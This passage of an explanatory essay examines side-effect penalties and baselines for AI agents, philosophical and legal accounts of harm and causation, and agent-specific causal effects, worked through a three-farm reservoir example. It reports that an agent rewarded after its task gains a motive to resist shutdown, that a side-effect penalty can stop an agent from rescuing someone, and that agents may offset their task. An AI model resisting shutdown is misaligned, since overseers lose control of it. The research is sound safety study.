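
The three rooms are tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The experiments are good evidence that certain combinations fail even under easy conditions, but much weaker evidence that the others would work elsewhere. The researchers don't claim to have a complete solution.

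### Delayed effects and the open door

Comparing the result with inaction at the last step misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has taken other actions, and the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a model simulates the future from two states, the one after the action and the one after doing nothing, with the agent inactive in both. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

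Two years later, four of the same five researchers argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) that this was not enough. They describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the agent's actions are compared with doing nothing more, which would also leave the vase broken, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away and no credit for closing the door. Comparing with inaction throughout does give the agent a reason to close the door, because the door would have stayed shut if the agent had never acted.

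Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues therefore distinguish between undoing the point of the task, such as by putting the vase back on the belt, and undoing a by-product of it. They recommend comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout, and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe.

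Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no end point. And an agent that goes on collecting rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the problem of offsetting remains unsolved. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a limited period with inaction over the same period. The agent would then shut the door behind it, but it would not try to reverse changes from long ago, which other people may have come to rely on.

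Much of this difficulty comes from penalising change itself. An assessor who wants to know whether the world got better can count improvements as positive and harms as negative, and the two inaction baselines then give the same total. Let E(s) be the world's score on a fixed end date if the agent does nothing from state s onwards. If the agent does nothing at step t or afterwards, the final score is E(sₜ₋₁), so the effect of the step from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ is E(sₜ) − E(sₜ₋₁). Over n steps, these effects add up to E(sₙ) − E(s₀). If step n falls on the end date, this is the actual final score minus the score after inaction throughout. This holds as long as chance events are the same in both futures. Opening the door scores −1 vase and closing it scores +1, for a total of 0. Taking the vase off the belt scores +1 and putting it back scores −1, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The penalties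 of 2018 don't add up this way because they either ignore improvements or count them as deviations too.

However, keeping the sign does not prevent interference. If A jams B's pump, the reservoir ends the month 10 units higher than it otherwise would, and an assessor who scores only water would count that as an improvement, so the score has to include B's harvest as well. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about a chemical plant. If the penalty depends only on the mass of waste the plant releases, the program running it may choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of harmless oxygen.

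A more recent experiment shows that a penalty for side effects can stop an agent from rescuing someone when the score leaves people out. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built gridworlds from an old Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one, the vat with the person inside stands on the agent's shortest route. An agent scored only on its route smashed the vat, and so freed the person, 98.7% of the time. Adding a penalty for side effects cut the rescue rate to 0.3%, because the agent now left the vat alone. The rate rose to 99.8% when the researchers also rewarded the agent for improving the other person's situation, as estimated from the agent's own experience of being stuck in a vat.

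### Worlds that nobody can replay

All the counterfactual baselines so far assume that someone can work out the one state that would have come about otherwise, which is impossible in a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might alter the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds, and so change who is born. Almost every action then has an enormous effect when compared with any single alternative history. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a penalty is based on such comparisons, a strong one stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one allows real damage as well as harmless changes.

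One proposal, which Lindner and colleagues take from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is to compare the probability of each state given what the agent did with its probability given the baseline behaviour. The assessor estimates both by averaging over all disturbances that did not come from the agent. If lifting a finger doesn't change the probability of a storm in Dhaka, then by this measure it has no effect on storms there, even if it in fact set one off.

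Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had already used a version of this idea to test agents in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their test levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each grid square lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small change can spread a long way. To find an agent's side effects, they let the agent finish and record the next 1,000 states of the board. They also run the board without the agent for the same length of time and record the next 1,000 states. They then work out how often each kind of cell occupies each square in the two sets, and calculate how much they would have to move, add or remove to turn one pattern into the other.

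When a board contains random elements, even two runs without an agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells, so the method cannot distinguish smaller effects from noise. It also assumes that the board settles into patterns that 1,000 consecutive states represent well, which is reasonable for the Game of Life but less plausible for a city.

Averaging over chance can also hide an action's effect. In a hot month, 16 units might evaporate from the reservoir instead of 10. If A draws 4, the month ends at 60, the same level as in a month of average heat when A draws 10, so A's restraint seems to have achieved nothing. The right comparison holds the heat fixed. If A had drawn 10 in the same hot month, the level would have been 54. Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar view in 2020. If there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into the room and knock over a vase, they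 want the agent not to interfere when that happens, but to avoid breaking the vase itself when it does not. The agent should therefore compare its effects with what was going to happen on that particular occasion. They admit that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical example to show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, so comparing survival probabilities shows no difference between the treatments. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it (0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all those treated), while treatment 1 kills no one.

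It seems best to hold fixed whatever the action could not have influenced, such as the heat, and to average only over what the action changes unpredictably. This requires a model of which things the action could influence. Building one is easy for the reservoir but may be impossible for the weather over Dhaka.

### Two accounts of harm

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about what it means to harm someone. On the temporal account, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, objects with the case of a doctor whose treatment slows a patient's worsening disease but doesn't stop it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, so the temporal account implies that the doctor harmed the patient, which is plainly wrong. Immerman concludes that a good baseline must hold external factors constant,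 as a clinical trial does by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. The disease is an external factor, like evaporation in the reservoir example.

In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the temporal comparison as an account of being in a harmed state, which is different from being harmed by someone. The patient in decline does suffer a harm, even though the decline could have been faster. It would be wrong to say that the doctor inflicted it, but a temporal account of harmed states does not imply that. Unruh grants that the counterfactual comparison captures our intuitions about who harmed whom.

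The temporal comparison still doesn't count someone as harmed if they were born with a painful condition and have never been better off. Unruh therefore combines it with an absolute standard. On the combined view, a person suffers harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than before.

This division is sensible, and it also applies to the reservoir. A village that depends on the water has reason to care that the level fell from 100 to 66, whoever caused it, and may need help because of it. The aspiration level of 50 units works like Unruh's absolute standard. Neither the fall nor a comparison with the aspiration level shows whether A's choice made things better, so Unruh's defence does not justify using the before-and-after comparison to test actions.

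On the counterfactual account, which Immerman describes as the most popular, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states this as the person being better off in the closest possible world (the one most like ours) where the event does not occur. The account handles the slow decline easily, but it has difficulty with preemption, where something worse would have happened anyway, and with failures to help.

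### The gift that never arrives

The standard example of the omission problem comes from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have enjoyed them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed Robin. Most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit him.

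Hanna accepts the surprising verdict that Batman's change of mind harms Robin. The Joker's meddling harms Robin, and it does so only by changing Batman's mind. Since the change of mind has exactly the same effect on Robin, it must harm him too, if only slightly. Hanna adds that calling something a harm does not settle how much it matters morally, and suspects that people hesitate to call Batman's choice harmful because it was not wrong. The argument is valid, but someone who finds the conclusion absurd can deny that the Joker harmed Robin. Hanna allows for this. One could, for example, require a harm to exceed some minimum size, although the same problem would arise with a larger gift.

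Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the counterfactual account, tries to avoid the verdict by arguing, as Hanna reports it, that it depends on how close the better world was. If Robin was about to get the clubs and someone had to step in to prevent it, we tend to see a harm. If someone would have had to step in for him to get them, we see a failure to benefit. Someone who selfishly drops a plan to give a gift probably had a shaky intention all along, so the world in which he gives it was never close. Hanna replies that this doesn't cover every case. A generous friend with a firm plan may drop it because a snobbish critic mocks the present, and then the world with the gift was very close.

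In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman instead changes the baseline, so that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the clubs, or even by giving them to the Joker, because Robin ends up just as he would have if Batman had done nothing to him. The new baseline also handles kind acts better. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with a few words, but you would otherwise have bought her lunch, which would have pleased her more. On the ordinary counterfactual account your words harmed her, but on Immerman's they did not, because they left her better off than if you had done nothing to her.

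For Richens and colleagues, the baseline is part of the question. Whoever asks about harm has to name a default action ā. If the outcome that would have followed from it is certain, the harm of an action a is

h = max(0, U(ā) − U(a)),

where U is how well off the affected person ends up. If it is uncertain, one averages h over what might have happened, given what did happen. Suppose that having the clubs is worth 1 and not having them is worth 0. Alice has no obligation to give Bob golf clubs, so the default is no gift and the harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them does a harm of max(0, 1 − 0) = 1.

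The table compares the four approaches on a few cases. For the temporal account, it compares the moments just before and just after the act.

| Case | Worse than before | Worse than if the agent had acted otherwise | Worse than nothing | Worse than the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor slows a patient's decline | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm (default: no treatment) |
| Batman keeps clubs he would have given away | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm (default: no gift) |
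| A shop assistant keeps clubs that Bob has paid for | No harm | Harm | No harm | Harm (default: hand them over) |
| An owner neglects a dog he would otherwise have fed | Harm | Harm | No harm | Harm (default: feed the dog) |

The last column matches ordinary judgement in every row, but only because someone picked a suitable default for each one. This makes the approach flexible, but people who would pick different defaults cannot use the formula to settle their argument.

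The gift also raises a question of timing. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. Immerman says that Batman's two acts together did Robin no harm, but the second act by itself did. The first verdict compares the result with what would have happened if Batman had never acted, and the second with what would have happened if he had given the clubs and left them with Robin. The vase that is taken off the belt and put back on has the same structure. An assessor using signed scores can report both verdicts without contradiction, with +1 for giving the clubs, −1 for taking them back, and 0 overall.

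### Doing nothing when one has duties

Two of the three baselines for artificial agents rely on inaction, as does Immerman's account of harm, but inaction is hard to define. For a cleaning robot it may simply mean standing still. Lindner and colleagues point out that for a program driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash, and a crash is a dangerous baseline. As Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018, a program driving along a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash caused by doing nothing. They suggest following the road as the baseline, but that doesn't help with other tasks.

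Even for farm A, inaction can mean at least two things. If someone has to start the pump by hand each morning, inaction means drawing 0 units. If the pump runs at its usual setting until someone changes it, inaction means drawing 10. The effect of drawing 4 is then −4 or +6, so the verdict depends on how the pump works, which seems odd. Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction as the agent never having been switched on. For farm A, that would mean imagining the valley without the farm, perhaps with another farm in its place.

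Choosing a comparison is harder when the agent has a duty to act. An owner who neglects a dog does nothing to it, so on Immerman's account he does not harm it. Immerman accepts this but says that neglect can still be very wrong, and far worse than many harms, partly because the owner took on an obligation and failed to meet it. This is consistent, but an assessor who relies on this account alone would find no fault with a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown.

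The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the agent had met its obligations and done no more. Neglect then counts as harm. Immerman rejects this baseline too, because people are sometimes obliged to do harm. If a parent is obliged to throw a stone at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, and the stone injures the dog, the baseline already includes that injury. The throw then doesn't count as harming the dog, even though it did.

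The examples that Richens and colleagues give support the same conclusion. A doctor who should have given treatment 1 but gave nothing has harmed the patient, compared with the default of giving it. A passer-by who did nothing has not harmed the patient, because the default for a passer-by is not to treat. In both cases the default depends on the person's duty. But if a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, then using the guidelines as the default means there is no harm, although the drug killed the patient. To find out what the drug did, one has to compare it with no treatment. Richens and colleagues offer no general way to choose a default. They compare the choice to deciding whether a clinical trial should test a drug against a placebo or against the best existing drug.

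Likewise, people who agree on every fact about the water can judge farm A's draw of 4 units differently because they disagree about what A owed. If A had promised B to draw only 2 units this month, the reservoir should have ended the month at 68 units, and drawing 4 left it 2 units short. Without the promise, a neighbour who expected A to draw its usual 10 would credit A with leaving 6 extra units.

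The choice of baseline doesn't change how A ranks its options, as long as A simply adds up gains and losses. Drawing 4 leaves 6 more units than drawing 10 on every baseline in this dispute. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any default, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default's expected utility. The default's expected utility is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

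But many people think that harms should count for more than benefits of the same size, in which case the choice of baseline can change the decision. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 does harm and treatment 1 does not, so a cautious doctor prefers treatment 1. If the baseline is treatment 2 instead, giving treatment 2 does no harm by definition, while treatment 1 does harm because some patients will die whom treatment 2 would have saved. The doctor should now prefer treatment 2, even though the survival rates and the doctor's caution have not changed.

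## Tracing an action's effect through other agents

The calculations so far have assumed that B and C draw their usual 10 units whatever A does. But a farm that sees its neighbour leave water unused may well take some of it. Suppose each farm may take over another's unused allowance, and B decides how much to draw after A has finished. When A draws 4 units, B takes over 4 of the 6 that A leaves, and so draws 14. C draws 10 and another 10 evaporate, so the month ends at 62 units. An ordinary month ends at 60, so A's restraint raises the level by only 2 units, where the earlier calculation gave 6. (If the rules forbade such transfers, B could not respond in this way.)

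Responses like B's can also make it hard to tell why an action made a difference. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) discusses an AI system that recommends treatments to a clinician, who can override them. Suppose a patient did badly and a different recommendation would have led to a better result. Anyone assessing the AI system needs to know whether the other treatment would have been better for the patient, or whether recommending it would only have prompted the clinician to choose something else.

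### Structural causal models

To separate these routes, one needs a model of what influences what. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each quantity, that give its value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that affects the quantity. If a, b and c are the three farms' draws and e is evaporation, the reservoir's equations are

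a = 10
b = 10 + min(4, 10 − a)
c = 10
level = 100 − e − a − b − c.

The second equation means that B takes whatever A leaves, up to 4 units. The only noise term is e, which is 10 this month. A change in A's draw changes B's, but not the other way around.

An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. If we replace a = 10 with a = 4, the other equations give b = 14 and a level of 62. This is a hard intervention, because it sets a quantity to a fixed value. A natural intervention sets a quantity to the value it would have had under some other intervention. For example, we can set B's draw to 14, the value it would have had if A had drawn 4, while A still draws 10. No such month could occur under the equations above, but imagining one helps isolate B's response.

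To work out what would have happened in a particular month, one infers the noise from the records, makes the intervention, and then recalculates everything downstream with the same noise. This holds the weather fixed, which a fair comparison requires.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a multi-agent Markov decision process. Like the transition system of Sierra and colleagues, this process has states and joint actions. It also assigns a probability to each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions, and each agent has a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state. The process runs for a fixed number of steps. The reservoir fits this description if we split the month into two steps. A draws in the first, the permit register then shows how much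 A has left, and B and C draw in the second.

### Splitting the total effect

Take the ordinary month as what actually happened, and ask what difference it would have made if A had drawn 4. Triantafyllou and colleagues define three effects on an outcome Y, which here is the water level at the end of the month:

- *Total counterfactual effect*: the expected value of Y if the agent had taken the alternative action, minus the actual value. For the reservoir this is 62 − 60 = +2.
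- *Total agent-specific effect*: the expected value of Y if the agent had kept to its actual action, but everyone had afterwards acted as they would have after the alternative, minus the actual value. In this mixed case A draws 10 and B draws 14, so the month ends at 56 and the effect is 56 − 60 = −4.
- *Reverse state-specific effect*: the expected value of Y in the same mixed case, minus its expected value if the agent had taken the alternative action. This is 56 − 62 = −6.

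Their theorem is that

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect.

For the reservoir, −4 − (−6) = +2. The proof takes one line because the level in the mixed case appears in both terms and cancels: (56 − 60) − (56 − 62) = 62 − 60. The theorem is an accounting identity that holds for any three numbers, so it must hold for the reservoir, but how informative it is depends on the choice of mixed case. Triantafyllou and colleagues present the theorem as an extension of Judea Pearl's 2001 formula, which divides an effect into direct and indirect parts.

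The reverse state-specific effect is the change in the reservoir's water if A's restraint were undone but B still behaved as if A had held back. That change is −6, and its negative, +6, is the water that A physically left behind.

The change in total harvest can be split the same way. The harvest falls from 30 units to 28 when A draws 4 and B responds. B's response alone would have raised it to 34, an agent-specific effect of +4. The reverse state-specific effect is 34 − 28 = +6, so the total change is 4 − 6 = −2. B's response therefore changes a trade of 6 units of harvest for 6 units of water into a trade of 2 for 2.

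### Why the definition runs in reverse

Another, perhaps more intuitive, way to measure the physical part of the effect is to let A draw 4 while B goes on drawing 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this the state-specific effect, and for the water level it is 66 − 60 = +6. Adding it to the agent-specific effect of −4 gives the right total only because the level depends on the sum of the draws.

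Suppose a village downstream gets water only if the reservoir ends the month with at least 60 units, and we score the outcome as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

| Case | A draws | B draws | Level | Village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 10 | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| A saves water and B responds | 4 | 14 | 62 | 1 |
| A draws as usual, B acts as if A had saved | 10 | 14 | 56 | 0 |
| A saves water, B acts as usual | 4 | 10 | 66 | 1 |

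The village gets its water both in the ordinary month and when A saves and B responds, so the total effect is 0. The agent-specific effect is 0 − 1 = −1 and the state-specific effect is 1 − 1 = 0, which add up to −1 instead of 0. Subtracting the reverse state-specific effect, 0 − 1 = −1, from the agent-specific effect gives the correct total, −1 − (−1) = 0.

However, the split can also start from the last row of the table. A's restraint with B acting as usual makes no difference to the village, and B's response then makes no difference either, so the parts are 0 and 0. On the theorem's split, B's response takes away the village's water and A's restraint restores it. Both splits add up to the correct total, so the theorem's use of one doesn't make it the only correct account of what B's response did. *COSAC* (2026) makes a related point about its method for assigning credit in teams whose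 members act in turn. The method's clean division between an agent's direct contribution and its influence on later agents depends on the team's reward being a sum of individual contributions.

### A simulated hospital and a gridworld

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the split on a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician either accepts it or chooses another. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

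In one failed run, the clinician accepted a recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. Because the treatment actually failed, the total effect of this change is also about 0.82. About 45.6% of the effect came through later actions by the clinician and the AI system, with the AI system contributing more. The other 54.4% came through the patient's condition.

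The agent-specific effect includes the clinician's own later choices, so it is not purely an effect through *other* agents. The distinction doesn't matter in the reservoir case, because A acts only once.

The researchers then took 600 failed runs and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The effects through the clinician alone and through the AI system alone did not add up to the effect through both, with discrepancies as large as 95%, so the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the joint effect. When they made the simulated clinician more trusting, and so less likely to override the AI system, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never intervened. This is a useful check that the method gives sensible answers, but it provides little evidence about real hospitals.

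Effects through other agents were also common in the earlier study of agent-specific effects. Close to 40% of the AI system's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone, even when the clinician's trust was fairly high (0.6 on a scale where 1 means never overriding the system).

The other experiment took place in a gridworld where two robots fetch coloured objects and carry them to delivery points. A language model acts as the planner, telling each robot what to pick up and where to take it. Some squares have random penalties, which are much smaller for a robot holding an object of the square's colour. In the actual run, both robots delivered pink objects and earned a total of 183.2 points. The researchers asked what would have happened if the second robot had disobeyed and picked up a green object. In the published replay,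 the planner redirects that robot to the green delivery point and the total rises to 199.0 points. The green object is worth less than the pink one, but the robot incurs smaller penalties on its way.

All of the agent-specific effect came from the second robot's later moves. The first robot did not respond to the change. The planner did respond, but its instructions have an effect only when a robot acts on them. As with the village, the agent-specific and state-specific effects did not add up to the total effect.

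Changing the planner's instruction instead, so that it sent the second robot to pick up the green object, had the same total effect as before. This time all of it came through the agents' responses, and the reverse state-specific effect was zero. Someone who counted only physical effects would conclude that the instruction had made no difference.

### What records cannot show

We know how B responds to A only because the example includes an equation for it. A regulator would have to infer B's response from records, and even perfect records may not be enough.

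Suppose B's response is less regular than the equation implies. Over many years, A has left either 4 or 6 units unused each month, and B has taken 4 of them half the time, whichever amount A left. Last month A drew 6 units, leaving 4, and B drew its usual 10, so the month ended at 64. What would have happened if A had drawn 4?

One possible explanation of the records is that B takes extra water whenever its own fields are dry, which happens in half of all months. B took nothing extra last month, so its fields were not dry and it would have drawn 10 whatever A did. Without A's extra restraint, the month would have ended at 66, so the effect of that restraint would have been +2.

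Another explanation is that B has two managers who take charge at random. The first takes over the water A leaves only when it is 6 units, and the second only when it is 4. Since B took over nothing when A left 4, the first manager must have been in charge. If A had left 6, B would have drawn 14, the month would have ended at 62, and the effect would have been −2.

Both explanations predict the same records, and would even if the regulator set A's draw at random, because each month shows B's response to only one of A's choices. So the regulator cannot tell from such data whether extra restraint by A would have raised or lowered the level last month. Two such managers would be unusual on a farm, but the regulator can rule them out only by using background knowledge about farms, which the records don't contain.

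*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar limit. When an agent intended one action, observation and controlled experiment, even combined, are generally not enough to calculate what effect a different action would have had without further assumptions. One remedy in the paper is to interrupt agents just before they act, record their intended actions, and randomise actions within groups that share an intention. This could help the regulator assess future months but not last month.

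Triantafyllou and colleagues make the effects calculable by assuming that the noise terms are independent of each other and that the model satisfies noise monotonicity. This means that the possible values of each quantity can be put in an order such that more noise never leads to a lower value, whatever the circumstances. In symbols, if u₁ < u₂, then

f(p, u₁) ≤ f(p, u₂)

for every combination p of the quantity's direct causes. If the noise in B's equation is how dry its fields are, the assumption is that drier fields never make B draw less. B then takes over A's water in the drier half of all months, whether A leaves 4 units or 6. This fits the first explanation and rules out the two managers, since switching from one manager to the other raises B's draw when A leaves 4 units and lowers it when A leaves 6.

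In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reproduce the observed behaviour of any multi-agent decision process. The assumption is therefore consistent with any observed behaviour, which makes it convenient but also impossible to disprove from such data.

The analyst also has to choose the right order. Amounts of water can naturally be ordered by size, but there may be no obvious order for a patient's conditions or for eight treatments. The researchers tested the effect of assuming a wrong order in a simulation of six agents moving through a network, where they knew the true model. A wrong order could cause large errors, although an exactly reversed one did relatively little harm. They did not know the true causal model for the sepsis simulation, so they repeated the later analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and reached similar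 conclusions. This suggests that those conclusions don't depend heavily on which order is chosen, but all of these runs assumed that some order was correct.

A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers that all compatible models allow. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) does this for a single decision-maker. In one of its examples, an action taken in one state leads to one outcome with probability 0.4 and to another with probability 0.6. After observing what the same action did in a different state, and with no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of each outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. A widely used causal model gives 0.35 and 0.65, but these figures look precise only because a particular model was chosen. The paper adds two assumptions, one of which is that observing an outcome cannot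 make it less likely in the counterfactual case. With both assumptions, the ranges narrow to exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

Even these ranges depend on the ordinary probabilities being known, but in practice someone has to estimate those probabilities from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows for both kinds of uncertainty. In its example of a sepsis patient, the best estimate implies that a different dose would have prevented a bad outcome, but other estimates that fit the data equally well may not.

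Without extra assumptions, the range for last month at the reservoir is −2 to +2. A regulator who reports +2 should add that this figure depends on an assumption about how B makes decisions.

### Credit and blame for what others choose

Suppose the regulator does know how B responds, as in the original example. A left 6 units, B took 4 of them, and the reservoir ended 2 units higher. It is not obvious whether A deserves credit for 6 units or 2.

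The case for 2 is that it is the difference A actually made. If B had taken all 6 units, A's restraint would have saved no water, and an A that cared about the reservoir would want to know this before giving up 6 units of harvest. Counting only physical effects would also excuse anyone who works through other people, like the planner in the gridworld. *COSAC* counts influence in this way. Later agents see what earlier ones did and adapt to it, so an agent's credit has to include the value of the changes it causes in their behaviour. This makes sense for a cooperative team that shares one reward and needs to learn what works. The farms have separate interests, so it is less clear that A should answer for what B does.

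The argument for counting only the 6 units A saved is that B made its own decision. Imagine that B resents A and draws an extra 12 units out of spite whenever A saves water. The reservoir then ends the month at 54, so the total effect of A's restraint is −6. If A can foresee this, drawing 10 units would leave more water in the reservoir. But it seems wrong to blame A for the lost water, because B could then make A guilty of almost anything by reacting badly enough.

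Courts have long dealt with this problem, mostly in cases about harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the main test of factual causation in English-speaking countries is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Under that test alone, A would be responsible for B's spite. But a later act by someone else can break the chain of causation if that person acts voluntarily, is a responsible agent, has a motive the defendant did not supply, and is seriously culpable, usually because they intended the harm.

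English criminal law uses a shorter version of the test, which is whether the other person's act was free, deliberate and informed. The Court of Appeal (2026) applied it to the case of Benjamin Field, whom a jury had convicted of murdering Peter Farquhar. Farquhar had died after taking a sedative with whisky. The court held that even if Field secretly intended Farquhar to die, that did not in law make Farquhar's decision to drink the whisky uninformed. It quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

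The two versions of the test can give different results for B. When B takes over 4 units, as the rules allow, its choice is free, deliberate and informed, so on the English test B caused the loss of those units. On the encyclopedia's conditions, B's choice does not break the chain, because it is not culpable. Spiteful B meets the conditions of both versions, at least if A did not provoke it.

Judges have taken a stricter line on pollution. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the House of Lords considered a company's liability for polluting water when the escape also depended on what a third party did. According to a summary in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, a third party's act does not cancel the effect of the defendant's act if the third party's act is an ordinary occurrence. By that standard A would be responsible for the 4 units, since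 neighbours ordinarily use water that is free to take, but perhaps not for an extraordinary act of spite. The judgment also explains that courts can reach such different answers when attributing responsibility because the answer depends on the rule they are applying.

The Supreme Court of Canada separated the two questions more sharply in October 2026. *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026) quotes its view that only factual causation is strictly a causal question, while how far liability should extend is a normative one. This distinction seems right for the reservoir too. Given the model, it is a fact that A's restraint raised the level by 2 units, but whether to credit A with 2 or 6 depends on what the credit is for. A regulator deciding whether to encourage saving should use 2, because that is how much water the policy would gain. A regulator who wants to know whether A did its part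 could reasonably use 6.

What the agent could have foreseen may also matter. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in the sepsis example should perhaps have predicted the drugs' effect on the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame, since the other 26.5% of the effect came through the AI system's responses. Similarly, A has a better excuse for overlooking B's response in the first month that transfers are possible than after B has taken over A's water every month for a year.

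Whatever the regulator decides, it has to count B's response only once. If it credits A with the total effect of +2 and B with −4 for the extra units it drew, the entries add up to −2, even though the reservoir ended 2 units higher. Crediting A with +6 and B with −4 gives the correct total of +2.

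## Dividing an outcome that several agents produce together

Suppose the farms cannot trade their permits, so B can no longer take the water A leaves. Suppose also that the fish in the reservoir die if it ends a month below 65 units. This month A and C each save 6 units by drawing 4 instead of 10. B draws its usual 10 and another 10 evaporate, so the reservoir ends the month at 72 units and the fish live.

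If either A or C alone had drawn 10, the month would have ended at 66 and the fish would still have lived. A counterfactual comparison therefore gives each farm an effect of 0 on the fish. But if both had drawn 10, the month would have ended at 60 and the fish would have died. A regulator who assesses the farms one at a time will conclude that nobody saved the fish, although A and C did so together.

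The same method can also count an outcome more than once. In an ordinary month all three farms draw 10, the reservoir ends at 60 and the fish die. Any one farm could have prevented this by saving 6 units, so the comparison attributes the loss of all the fish to each farm. Effects on the water do add up, since A's 6 units and C's 6 units make up the full difference between reservoir levels of 72 and 60. The fish, like the village downstream, depend on a threshold, so effects on them need not add up.

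### Overdetermination, preemption and groups of acts

The month in which A and C both save is a case of overdetermination, where each of several acts was enough to produce the outcome. In a case of preemption, one act produced the outcome, but another would have produced it if the first had not occurred. Suppose C waits to see what A does and saves water only if A has not. A saves 6 units, C sees this and draws 10, and the month ends at 66. If A had drawn 10, C would have saved 6, and the month would still have ended at 66. A's restraint therefore made no difference to the fish, even though it was A who left the water they needed.

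Both kinds of case are problems for the counterfactual account of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses Ben Bradley's example of Batman dying of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm. The paper also describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just as nearby rebels were about to kill everyone there. The account implies that the drone did the refugees no harm, which few people would accept.

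Neil Feit's *Plural Harm* (2015) keeps the counterfactual comparison but applies it to several events at once. Events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. The same is true of benefits. The fish would have died if neither A nor C had saved water, so the two farms' water savings together benefited the fish.

This surely describes the month correctly, but we have to limit which acts go into the group. If A, C and a passing cyclist had all behaved differently, the fish would also have died. Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) started much of this debate, counted only the smallest group whose members would all have had to act differently to change the outcome, which excludes the cyclist. But there can be more than one such group. Suppose the fish need 70 units and all three farms save 6, so the month ends at 78. The fish survive if one farm draws its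 full 10 instead (72) but not if two do (66), so any two of the farms form a smallest group.

A verdict about a group also doesn't settle how to judge its members. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, raises this problem for the idea that groups have duties of their own. Even if A and C together ought to save the fish, it is unclear what A, as only one member, should do when the group's duty conflicts with A's own.

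### Finding the actual cause

Beckers and colleagues start instead from actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about. They use structural causal models, like the one that traced B's response to A. An event rather than some alternative to it caused one outcome rather than another if:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
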